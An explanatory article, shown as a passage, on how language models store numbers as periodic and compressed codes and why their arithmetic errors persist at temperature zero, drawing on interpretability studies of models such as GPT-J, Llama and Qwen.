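# How neural networks represent numbers, and why their arithmetic errors persist at zero temperature

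## From a written sum to a written answer

Large language models are neural networks that write text one small piece at a time. For each piece, the network scores a long list of candidates, and a program picks one, usually partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero, the program always picks the candidate with the highest score. People often use this setting for calculations because the answer to a sum shouldn't depend on chance. The network learns to do sums during training rather than being given the rules of addition, and its method may differ from the column method taught in schools.

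The wrong answers do not go away. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, set Qwen3-4B, a small model with public weights, to temperature zero and asked it for this total:

651507672825 + 369229089834 + 294552136401

The correct answer is 1315288899060. Qwen3-4B wrote 1315289000060, which is 101,000 too much. The first six digits are right, but the model wrote 9 instead of 8 for the seventh. A second attempt under identical conditions would repeat the same computation and produce the same 9.

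Much larger models also make such mistakes on longer numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked seven systems from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to add pairs of random numbers. The test had 100 problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Most of the systems already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. Only a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code stayed nearly perfect, and it still made errors when it skipped the code or miscopied the result.

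To see why temperature zero leaves such errors in place, it helps to follow the sum through the network.

### From digits to hidden states

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Qwen3's tokenizer gives each digit its own token, so each number in the sum above takes up twelve positions. GPT-5's tokenizer cuts a numeral into groups of three digits from the left and puts any leftover digits in a shorter last group, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. According to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), two older models, GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B, have single tokens for the whole numbers up to 361 and 999 respectively. In every case the token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, and its place there need not be related to the size of the number.

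The network then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that has 2,560 entries in Qwen3-4B. Each layer revises the list at every position in the prompt without changing its length. The list at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state.

Qwen3-4B revises its hidden states in 36 rounds, and each round consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron). Leaving out some rescaling, one round takes a hidden state h and does this:

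h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes attention layers as usually carrying information from one token position to another, and MLP layers as transforming it at a single position. Both kinds of layer add their output to the hidden state, so a hidden state late in the network is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added.

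An attention layer computes three short lists of numbers for each position, called the query, the key and the value. To update a position, the layer multiplies that position's query with the keys of all positions up to and including it, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through an example with the three tokens "refund", "order" and "please". With the numbers they chose, the last position takes 30.9% of its update from "refund", 44.0% from "order" and 25.1% from itself. In a long addition, attention has to combine digits from the same column that are a dozen or more tokens apart.

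An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a large table of learned numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result (the original function sets negative values to zero), and multiplies the output by a second table.

The two roles are easy to see in a small model that *Assign and Add* (2026) analyzes. The model does modular addition, in which totals wrap around as hours do on a clock. At the equals sign, where the answer has to appear, the second attention layer puts most of its weight on the two numbers to add, such as 7 and 9. The input to the MLP layer then closely resembles two overlaid contributions, one from each number, and the MLP layer turns them into the sum.

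Researchers reach findings like this one with two tools, probes and interventions. A probe is a small model trained to read a quantity, such as a digit or a carry, from a network's hidden states. If it succeeds, the information is present, though the network may not use it. In an intervention, researchers change a hidden state and check whether the answer changes as predicted. If it does, the network uses what they altered.

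A powerful enough probe can compute the quantity on its own from loosely related signals, so Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random labels. An intervention that changes nothing is weak evidence, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

Wen and colleagues used both tools on Qwen3-4B. In one intervention, they computed the direction from the average hidden state behind a correct 4 to the average behind a correct 5, using states from the end of the network. In both groups of problems, the column's digits had the same sum, up to a multiple of ten, but the carry differed. They then pushed individual states in that direction. When the model had wrongly written 4 for 5, a push of about 0.3 changed its answer to 5. It took about 0.5 to change a 4 that was correct and secure. The digit the model writes therefore depends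 on where the hidden state lies along a continuous scale, and some states lie closer to the boundary between digits than others.

### From hidden states to a digit

After the last layer the network needs only the hidden state at the final position, h. It holds one learned list of numbers w for every token i in the vocabulary, and it scores each token by multiplying that list with h, entry by entry, and adding up the products, plus a constant b for the token:

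zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

The score z is the token's logit. Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. A formula known as softmax turns them into probabilities, and the temperature T enters here:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. Dividing by a small T widens the gaps between the logits and concentrates the probability on the token with the highest logit, while a large T narrows the gaps and spreads the probability out. Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for programmers, lists 1.0 as the default temperature and 0.0 as the lowest.

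The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero. Software treats that setting as a special case and picks the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. If two tokens tie exactly, a fixed convention breaks the tie, such as choosing the one with the lower vocabulary number. The software then appends the chosen token to the prompt, and the network computes the next one. In the Qwen3-4B example, the wrong 9 became part of the input from which the model computed the eighth digit.

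Take that seventh digit again. The three digits in its column are 7, 9 and 2, which make 18. The columns to the right come to 899,060, short of the million that would send a 1 to the left, so the correct digit is 8. A 9 would have been right with a carry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 9 had a logit of 5.0 and the 8 a logit of 4.6, and that all other tokens were too far behind to matter. The chance of each digit then depends on the temperature alone:

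| Temperature | Chance of 9 (logit 5.0) | Chance of 8 (logit 4.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

The logits are the same in every row. The correct digit, 8, has the lower logit, so reducing the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the error rate from 60% to 98%, and at zero the error is certain. If the logits were swapped, so that the 8 had 5.0 and the 9 had 4.6, the same reduction would lower the error rate from 40% to 2%, and at zero there would be no error. Lowering the temperature makes the model choose the digit with the highest logit more often, but it doesn't change which digit that is.

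Temperature zero also hides how close the top two logits were. The difference between them, here 0.4, is called the margin. Someone who asked a hundred times at temperature 1 would see each digit dozens of times and might start to doubt the answer. At temperature zero, a margin of 0.4 gives the same answer every time, just as a margin of 10 does.

Real tests show both effects together. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tested how well Phi-4 could convert tree-shaped expressions into text and back, varying the temperature in steps of 0.1. Only 13.9% of the round trips came out right at temperature 1, compared with 30.7% at 0.4 and 35.7% at zero, the best result in the range. Random draws had evidently been spoiling many answers that the model could get right, but nearly two thirds of the round trips still failed without them. Lowering the temperature hardly affected the simplest expressions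 and helped the deepest most, raising their success rate from 12.7% to 34.6%, presumably because a longer output involves more random draws that can go wrong.

An answer can also count as wrong for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. In *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), nearly all of OLMoE-7B's failures under greedy decoding were due to extra text around the number. All of Qwen2.5-3B's failures, under every decoding setting compared, were wrong values in the right format. This consistency across settings is expected when the error arises in the computation that produces the logits.

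Greedy decoding is not always the best choice. With it, models that write out long reasoning before they answer can get stuck repeating the same few steps. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) traces these loops to small errors in what a model has learned, which recur each time the model returns to the same decision. Raising the temperature breaks many of the loops but doesn't correct the learned errors.

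### Three meanings of "probabilistic"

People often explain a language model's wrong sum by calling the model probabilistic, which can mean at least three different things. Setting the temperature to zero addresses only part of one of them.

It can refer to the probability distribution over output tokens, which in the example is 60% for the 9 and 40% for the 8. At temperature zero the program stops sampling from this distribution, but the logits behind it don't change, and the 9's logit is still 0.4 higher than the 8's.

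Representation can also mean the way a network holds numbers internally. A pocket calculator stores each binary digit in a circuit that is either on or off, whereas a language model spreads a number over many activations, partly in patterns that repeat as the number grows. It computes with those patterns only approximately, which shows even in very short sums. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* tests three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Each answer is a single token, so an error can't come from an earlier digit of the answer. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% of the sums right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. The computation is approximate but deterministic. Hydari and Iqbal explain that it is a sequence of multiplications, additions and simple functions, with only one possible result once the tokens, weights and numerical conditions are fixed.

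Finally, the word can refer to small numerical differences between runs. Anthropic notes on the same reference page that results at temperature 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic". Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to servers processing many requests together, because the size of the group affects the order in which the machine adds rounded numbers. These differences can change the choice when two logits are nearly equal, but they don't correct a wrong digit that leads by a wide margin.

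The word "noise" causes a similar confusion in research on arithmetic. Wen and colleagues describe carrying errors with a formula in which the model estimates what the lower columns contribute, adds a random error, and rounds the result down to a whole carry. They fitted the size of that error to 10,000 different problems. All the answers came from greedy decoding, so the random term describes how the estimate's error varies from problem to problem, not between attempts at the same problem. Bie and colleagues more simply treat each column where a carry is a close call as a biased coin flip. They also fitted their model across many different problems, so a good fit doesn't show whether the outcome would change if the same problem were repeated.

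An old bathroom scale behaves in much the same way. A person who weighs 71 kilograms gets the same wrong reading every morning, perhaps 400 grams too low. At 72 kilograms the scale may read 300 grams too high, so its errors for a hundred different people would look random on a plot.

Language models can show this regularity even with sampling on. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical items in strings of growing length. Each model made only isolated errors up to a certain length, beyond which exact answers soon became rare. For the nine models that don't let users control the temperature, Dai and Fan repeated the measurement around this limit five times. The standard deviation of the limit was between 0.7% and 6% of its length, although scans that started from short strings varied more, and a single scan could differ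 from the rest by 20 to 30%.

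## The repeating patterns in which numbers are stored

GPT-J, a public model from 2021, has 4,096 activations in its hidden state at each token position, and a number such as 47 is stored only as a pattern across many of them. To find the pattern, researchers feed a model 0, 1, 2 and so on, and plot how the activations change as the number grows. Some combinations of activations rise steadily, which gives a rough magnitude. Others rise and fall in waves, each of which repeats after a fixed distance called its period. A wave with period 10 has the same height at 7, 17 and 47, so it tracks the last digit, and a wave with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. A Fourier transform, a standard method for splitting a curve into waves, measures the strength of the wave at each period.

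Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found such periodic features, also called Fourier features, in the number embeddings of many models. Periods 2, 5 and 10 were prominent. In their account, the slow waves give a number's approximate size and the fast waves give its remainders, such as the remainder after division by 2, which shows whether the number is even.

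They also traced the waves to pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. They trained the pre-trained GPT-2-XL further on sums of numbers up to 260, and it got 99.74% of unseen sums right. The same network trained only on the sums, from random starting weights, developed no such waves and made more errors. When they gave this second network the pre-trained network's embeddings, it learned to get every test sum right.

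### A line and four circles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark turned this kind of observation into a formula. They ran GPT-J on the numbers 0 to 360 and analyzed the hidden states after the first layer. The same three periods stood out. For the numbers 0 to 99, the direction in which the hidden states varied most also rose almost in a straight line. They therefore modeled the hidden state h of a number a as

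h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

B(a) is a list of nine numbers, and C is a table of fitted coefficients that spreads those nine over the 4,096 activations. A cosine and a sine with the same period are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and the point goes round once per period. Add the steady first term, and the point climbs as it turns, like the wire of a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a helix for this reason. (The sine with period 2 is zero at every whole number, so that "circle" has only two points on it, one for even numbers and one for odd.)

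The angle of a number on each circle is 360° × a/T, where T is the period, after dropping full turns. For 47 the angles are:

| Period | Angle of 47 | What the angle tracks | Distance between neighbouring positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | odd or even (odd) | 180° |
| 5 | 144° | remainder after division by 5 (2) | 72° |
| 10 | 252° | last digit (7) | 36° |
| 100 | 169.2° | last two digits (47) | 3.6° |

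Suppose the network's approximate computation turns every angle 10 degrees too far. On the period-10 circle, the point lands at 262°. The digit 7 belongs at 252° and 8 at 288°, so the last digit is still clearly 7. On the period-100 circle, the point lands at 179.2°, which corresponds to 49.8, almost 3 above the correct value of 47.

The two readings together still give the right number, because 47 is the closest number to 49.8 that ends in 7. The slow circle only has to be accurate to within 5, because the fast ones supply the last digit. If the slow circle were off by 20 degrees, it would point to 52.6. The closest number ending in 7 would then be 57, and the result would be wrong by exactly 10.

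47 and 147 have the same angles on all four circles, so only the first term of the formula, a itself, separates them. Kantamneni and Tegmark limited their formula to 0 to 99 because GPT-J's steady trend breaks off sharply at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently.

Even a straight line that fits a model's number representations closely would be a poor basis for arithmetic on its own. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's hidden states for 0 to 99, and it explained 99.7% of the variation. They then added pairs of numbers along the line and took the nearest point as the answer. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80%. They suggest that the circles work as a kind of error correction.

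To check that the network uses the helix, they also ran GPT-J on a sum, computed the helix version of the first number's hidden state, and inserted it into a run on a sum with a different first number. If the helix holds the information the network uses, the logit of the first sum's answer should rise. Inserting the complete original hidden state raised it by as much as 8.34, the helix by 7.21, and the circles without the line by 6.83. Two alternatives with as many terms as the helix raised it less. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data varies most without assuming any shape, gave 6.13 with nine directions. A polynomial gave 3.09.

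Two controls support the result. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just anything. When Kantamneni and Tegmark erased the helix from the hidden state, the answers got worse by about as much as when they erased the whole state. Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results for the numbers being added.

The evidence for the choice of periods is weaker. The peak at period 2 appeared when the researchers analyzed 360 numbers and vanished when they analyzed 361. They picked period 100 partly because people count in tens. The helix also preserved less of what GPT-J used than the PCA directions did on three tasks other than addition and subtraction: dividing by 5 and dropping the remainder, multiplying by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0. GPT-J's hidden states evidently contain information about numbers that the helix formula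 misses.

### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, propose a somewhat different arrangement, in which each digit has its own ten-position circle. For 47, the 7 sits at 252° on the units circle, as in the helix, and the 4 sits at 144° on the tens circle.

The two proposals treat the tens differently. On the helix's period-100 circle, 49 and 50 are 3.6 degrees apart. On a circle for the tens digit, they are 36 degrees apart, while 40 and 49 are at the same point.

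Levy and Geva started by looking at the errors that models make. On 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the answer was 833, the model was more likely to write something like 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. A model that stored a number as a position on a scale should instead miss by a little. On sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, and it often wasn't the last one. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern on sums of twenty numbers.

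In another test, Llama 3 8B had to choose the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171. It got 6% of the pairs wrong when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. If the model compared positions on a scale, it would make the fewest errors when the hundreds differed, because those numbers are furthest apart.

These errors are stronger evidence against a plain scale than against the helix, which can also produce a miss of exactly ten, as the 57 above shows. Levy and Geva found more direct evidence using probes. They trained a separate circular probe for each digit on hidden states for numbers up to 2,000, then tested the probes on 200 held-out numbers. In base 10, the probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. When the same numbers were written in other bases, accuracy was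 usually below 20%, though it was higher in base 5. A single circular probe for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time. Llama 3 has one token for each number up to 999 and Mistral has one token per digit, so the digit-by-digit pattern doesn't simply copy how the tokenizer splits a numeral.

The network uses these circles but probably doesn't rely on them alone. Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B prompts of the form "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The model wrote exactly the intended number in only 10 to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A random replacement would be expected to give the exact number 0.1% of the time, and a similar push along a straight line worked less than 1% of the time. Levy and Geva suggest that the network may hold a second version of the number, or may have copied some of the information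 elsewhere before the layer at which they intervened.

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) observed digits acting separately in Mistral 7B, which gives each digit its own token. In the problem 5678 + 1234, they replaced the hidden state at the 7 with the state from a 9. The model's answer changed from 6912 to 6932, the sum of 5698 and 1234.

### How exact the stored number is

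In their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues used linear probes to predict the logarithm of numbers with two to ten digits from the hidden states of LLaMA-2 and Mistral 7B. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer, but fewer than half came within 1% of the number. Either the models stored numbers imprecisely, or they stored them in a form that a linear probe cannot read. A more flexible probe did no better, which seemed to point to imprecise storage.

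Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* by changing the probe. They tried four probes on embeddings from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, which all have one token for each number from 0 to 999. One probe was linear and one predicted the number's logarithm. The other two compared an embedding with a template for each of the 1,000 numbers and picked the best match. One used templates built from binary digits, and the other used templates built from sines and cosines. The sine and cosine probe consistently beat the other three and recovered the numbers almost perfectly in nearly every model.

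The linear probe fails because it must be accurate to within half a unit, or 0.05% of the range, to identify a number between 0 and 999 correctly. The fast waves hold the information about the last digit, but a weighted sum cannot use it. A wave with period 10 returns to the same height every ten numbers, so it cannot help build a value that keeps rising. The linear probe therefore has to rely on the slow waves, which locate the number only roughly. The wave probe combines all the periods, much as the worked example combined 49.8 with the final 7.

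Templates that follow a formula also let a probe identify numbers it wasn't trained on. A model has only one embedding for 47, so a probe trained on that embedding has no other example of 47 to be tested on. Kadlčík and colleagues split the numbers into twenty groups and tested the probe on each group after training it on the others. The wave formula supplies templates for the unseen numbers, which an ordinary classifier would lack because it can only memorize the numbers it has seen.

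To check that their wave-based probe didn't simply find waves in any data, Kadlčík and colleagues applied it to random vectors and to real embeddings with the numbers shuffled. It scored zero on both. It also failed on one real model, OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little sign of waves. That model still got only 0.05% of its additions and 0.37% of its subtractions wrong, so a network can do accurate arithmetic with a different encoding that nobody has yet described.

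The two studies are not directly comparable because Zhu and colleagues examined hidden states for numbers of up to ten digits, which take several tokens, whereas Kadlčík and colleagues examined the embeddings of single tokens. The second study is convincing because the researchers ran the linear and wave probes on the same data.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) applied the wave probe to layers inside the network in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, a follow-up by an overlapping team. They collected numbers from ordinary text about subjects such as medicine and cooking, and trained a probe for every layer of six models. Most of the probes recovered more than 90% of the numbers, including numbers that were not in their training data. Numbers were hardest to recover from the first and last layers. A probe trained on one middle layer usually worked on the others,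 so the code changes little across those layers. But probes trained only on artificial sums did poorly on ordinary text.

Longer numbers are harder to recover from a single hidden state. In Llama 3.2 1B, Štefánik and colleagues tried to recover every token of a long number from the hidden state at its last token. They got the preceding token right 99% of the time. For numbers longer than three tokens (a billion and above), accuracy dropped quickly, and the fifth token back was almost unreadable. The model still has access to those earlier digits, because attention layers can look them up in the hidden states at their own positions.

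If the numbers going into a sum are stored this well, faulty storage can explain only some of the wrong answers. Kadlčík and colleagues found that the wave probe misread a number in 5% of failed additions in Llama 3 1B, 8% in Llama 3 8B and 41% in OLMo 2 13B. These figures may overstate the role of faulty storage, because a probe that misreads many numbers will misread one in many failed sums by chance.

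A small intervention suggests that part of the link is causal. The probe gave the wrong number for four embeddings in Llama 3 1B, those of 0, 4, 977 and 999. When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted these embeddings to fit the wave pattern, the error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

### The comparison with the human sense of number

People can judge quantities without counting, and psychologists call this ability the approximate number system. Someone can see at a glance that 30 dots are more than 20, but not that 30 are more than 29. The ability follows Weber's law, which relates the smallest difference ΔS that a person can notice to the size S of the quantity:

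ΔS / S = k

The constant k is the Weber fraction. If k is 0.2, a person can just tell 10 from 12, and 100 from 120. A logarithmic internal scale would behave this way because it puts 10 and 20 as far apart as 100 and 200. Several studies have found such a compressed scale in language models, though it explains less than its resemblance to human perception suggests.

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, took numbers from 1 to 20 and from around successive powers of ten, and used PCA to project their hidden states onto the direction of greatest variation. They then measured the factor by which the gaps between successive groups grew. This factor would be 10 on an evenly spaced number line and 1 on a logarithmic line, where all the gaps are equal. In six models it was between 0.54 and 1.33.

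However, the result depends on which direction is used. When AlQuabeh and colleagues looked for the direction that best tracks the value, the factor ranged from 1.15 to almost 15. In Llama 3.1 8B, the PCA direction barely kept the numbers in order. In Pythia-2.8B, strings of random letters with the same token lengths as the numbers produced nearly the same factor (0.53 against 0.54) and almost as orderly a line. The direction accounted for only half as much of the variation in the letter strings as in the numbers, but some of the apparent number line may still reflect how many tokens a numeral has.

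In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) measured the distances between the hidden states for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. Throughout the upper half of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, logarithmic spacing fitted these distances better than even spacing. In the best layers of Llama, the correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 for logarithmic spacing and 0.51 to 0.69 for even spacing. Logarithmic spacing also fitted better in a third model, Qwen 2.5 7B, though the fit was weaker.

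This test could hardly have detected the fast waves. Of the numbers above 10 in Cacioli's list, all but 15 are multiples of ten, which all fall on the same point of each circle with period 2, 5 or 10. A code made of circles would also produce distances that level off, since two points on a circle can never be farther apart than its diameter. Cacioli accepts that many smooth forms of compression would give similar correlations, and claims only that the distances are compressed, not that the model stores a logarithm.

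Models' judgments of numbers also reflect a compressed scale. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. Logarithmic distance alone explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings. Adding the number of digit changes, insertions and deletions needed to turn one numeral into the other raised this to 73%. When ordinary distance replaced logarithmic distance, the two measures together explained only 57%.

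The digit effect differs from a sense of quantity because, measured by the number of changed digits, 100 is as close to 200 as it is to 101. When Marjieh and colleagues marked the numerals as integers, the effect shrank but did not disappear. Models that turn whole texts into vectors for search engines show the effect even more strongly. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports that their similarity scores follow the overlap between the written numerals more closely than the distance between the numbers.

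Cacioli tested whether models follow Weber's law by asking them to compare quantities written in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama 3 8B was right 75% of the time when the larger quantity exceeded the smaller by 5%, and 89% when it was three times as large. Its Weber fraction was 0.20, within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but the margin of error runs from 0.04 to 0.36. Qwen's was 0.18, with an even wider margin. Mistral's was 0.53, and the difference between the numbers predicted its answers better than their ratio did. Mistral has much the same compressed spacing as Llama, so the spacing alone doesn't produce humanlike judgments.

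An intervention supports the same conclusion. Cacioli pushed the hidden states along the direction that tracks magnitude and checked whether the comparisons changed. At an early layer of Llama, the push moved the probability of the answer by about 3 percentage points, four times as much as a push in a random direction. At a late layer, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest, it had little more effect than a random push. The late layers may still use magnitude in a way that a push along a single line doesn't affect, but this test gives no evidence that the clearest logarithmic spacing helps the model compare numbers.

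The human approximate number system is also less exact than a language model's code. Under Weber's law, people can't tell 947 items from 948 at a glance. In a language model, the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the period-2 circle, just as 7 and 8 do, and Llama 3 8B compared quantities written in digits correctly 99.9% of the time. The approximate number system resembles at most the rough, slowly varying part of the model's code. People get exact answers by other means, such as counting and written digits.

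The compressed part may come from the text that models learn from. Cacioli counted six million whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 in a collection of web pages and found that large numbers are much rarer than small ones, with frequency falling in a regular way. A system with limited room does best to spread out common values and crowd together rare ones, and for this kind of distribution the best spacing is roughly logarithmic. The same reasoning is a standard explanation of Weber's law in animals. For language models, the evidence is only a correlation, because Cacioli did not train any models on text with a different mix of numbers.

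### Why different models arrive at similar codes

The waves are very similar across models. Štefánik and colleagues compared the number embeddings of eight models from three families and found that the same 63 periods were strongest in all eight. They excluded models above 30 billion parameters, so their comparison did not include OLMo 2 32B, the only known exception.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined a wider range of systems and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in all of them. The systems included GPT-2, the much larger DeepSeek-V3, language models that are not transformers, and word embeddings from the 2010s. The peaks even appeared in the text itself, in counts of how often each number occurs. People write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than 47 or 203, so the counts rise and fall at regular intervals.

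A peak that comes from mere counts cannot be much use for arithmetic. Fu and colleagues therefore asked for more: whether a linear probe can sort the embeddings into groups by remainder, for example by last digit. They proved that a peak at the matching period is necessary for this but does not guarantee it. Their proof uses an embedding that consists of a single value,

e(n) = A · (n mod 10) + B · ⌊n/10⌋

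where n mod 10 is the last digit and ⌊n/10⌋ is the rest of the number. With A = 5 and B = 0.03, every number below 1,000 that ends in 7 lies between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 start at 40, so the last digits form separate groups. With B = 31, the number 47 lands on 159, between 50 at 155 and 51 at 160. The groups are now hopelessly mixed, yet the peak at period 10 is exactly as high as before.

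Real networks show the same split. Fu and colleagues trained several types of network on the same 10 billion tokens of web text and scored how well a linear probe could read a number's last digit from the embeddings, from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect). A transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time, scored about 0 even though it had a stronger peak than the transformer. Part of the reason is how the layers are connected. When Fu and colleagues let each LSTM layer add its output to its input, as transformer layers do, the score rose to 39.

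They then altered the training text to see what the transformer had learned from. When they replaced every number with a random one, while keeping each number as common as before, the peaks survived but the score fell to chance. When they moved whole runs of numbers from one document to another, so that the numbers no longer matched the words around them, the score fell from 85 to 29. When they left the text intact but prevented the model from seeing two numbers together, the score was 45. Models therefore learn usable last digits both from the words around a number and from other numbers nearby.

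The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, made a smaller difference. The transformer scored 85 with a recent optimizer called Muon and 72 with the widely used AdamW. Mamba-2, a different type of network, scored slightly higher with AdamW (80) than with Muon (77). The peaks looked nearly the same with either optimizer.

Tokenization mattered most when Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition. In one setup, the numbers had up to nine digits, split into tokens of three. With both optimizers, the embeddings separated numbers almost perfectly by parity, remainder after division by 5, and last digit. In the other setup, where every number and every sum was a single token, the embeddings varied with the optimizer and the random starting weights, and the separation scores stayed near chance. The second result agrees with what Zhou and colleagues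 had seen when they trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on single-token sums.

The explanation is that cutting numbers into tokens forces the totals to wrap around. Each three-digit token c of the answer depends on the matching tokens a and b and on a carry γ, which is 0 or 1:

c = (a + b + γ) mod 1000

When a tokenizer splits numbers into three-digit groups, adding 700 and 600 has to produce the token 300 and carry a 1 to the token on its left. Circles suit a quantity that starts again from zero, and circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 also fit the task because those numbers divide 1,000. When the whole sum is one token, nothing wraps around, so circles offer no particular advantage.

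The base in which numbers are written also influences which periods appear. Fu and colleagues trained models on addition in base 15 and got clean groups for periods 3, 5 and 15. In base 16 they got none. They attribute this to the factors of the base: 10 is 2 × 5 and 15 is 3 × 5, and in each case the two factors have no common factor, so a network can work on each part separately. Because 16 is a power of 2, it does not split that way.

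In existing models trained on ordinary text, numbers are grouped nearly perfectly by their remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 at every size Fu and colleagues tested, from 124 million to 671 billion parameters. Grouping by other remainders depends more on the model. A probe for remainders after division by 7 scored no better than chance on Llama 3 8B but 84 on DeepSeek-V3, so a large model's embeddings can contain more than the four circles of the helix.

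Clean groups also appear to help with arithmetic. Fu and colleagues took the transformer trained on normal text and the one trained on text with random numbers, and trained both further on six-digit and nine-digit sums. Both had the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, but the one that also had clean groups learned to add much faster.

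## How a network adds two stored numbers

When a prompt ends in "36 + 59 =", the hidden states for 36 and 59 are at two different token positions, and the network has to produce the answer from the hidden state at the equals sign. Attention layers can copy information about both numbers to that last position. The addition itself is harder to see. Most of the research uses sums whose answers fit in one token, so the network does the whole calculation in a single pass.

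### Adding angles on a clock

If a network stores numbers as positions on circles, adding two numbers amounts to adding their angles. On the four circles found in GPT-J, the sum of 36 and 59 works out like this:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | What the sum tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | remainder 0 after division by 5 |
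| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | last digit 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | last two digits 95 |

On the period-10 circle, the angles add up to one and a half turns. A full turn ends where it began, so the remaining half turn gives the digit 5, much as five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Researchers call this method the Clock algorithm and first found it in tiny networks trained on modular addition.

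The network holds the coordinates of each point, a cosine and a sine, and not the angle itself. Adding the coordinates of two points does not give the point at the combined angle. Write α = 2πa/T for the angle of a number a on the circle with period T, and β = 2πb/T for the angle of b. Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

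sin(α + β) = sin α · cos β + cos α · sin β

Since α + β equals 2π(a + b)/T, the left-hand sides are the coordinates of a + b on the same circle. On the period-10 circle, 36 has the coordinates (−0.81, −0.59) and 59 has (0.81, −0.59). The first identity gives −0.66 − 0.35, which is −1 after rounding, and the second gives −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The point (−1, 0) lies at 180°, the position of the digit 5.

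Every term in these identities multiplies a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. An attention layer can put both sets of coordinates into one hidden state by averaging, but averaging doesn't multiply one set by the other, so that step is left to the MLP layers. Each neuron in an MLP layer computes a weighted sum and applies a nonlinear function to it. If a neuron squared the sum x + y, the result would be x² + 2xy + y², which contains the product xy, and other neurons could cancel the two squares. Real neurons use other curved functions, which can approximate products in a similar way.

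In the small modular-addition model of *Assign and Add*, each neuron's input combines two almost exact cosines, one for each number, so the nonlinear function can form a product from them.

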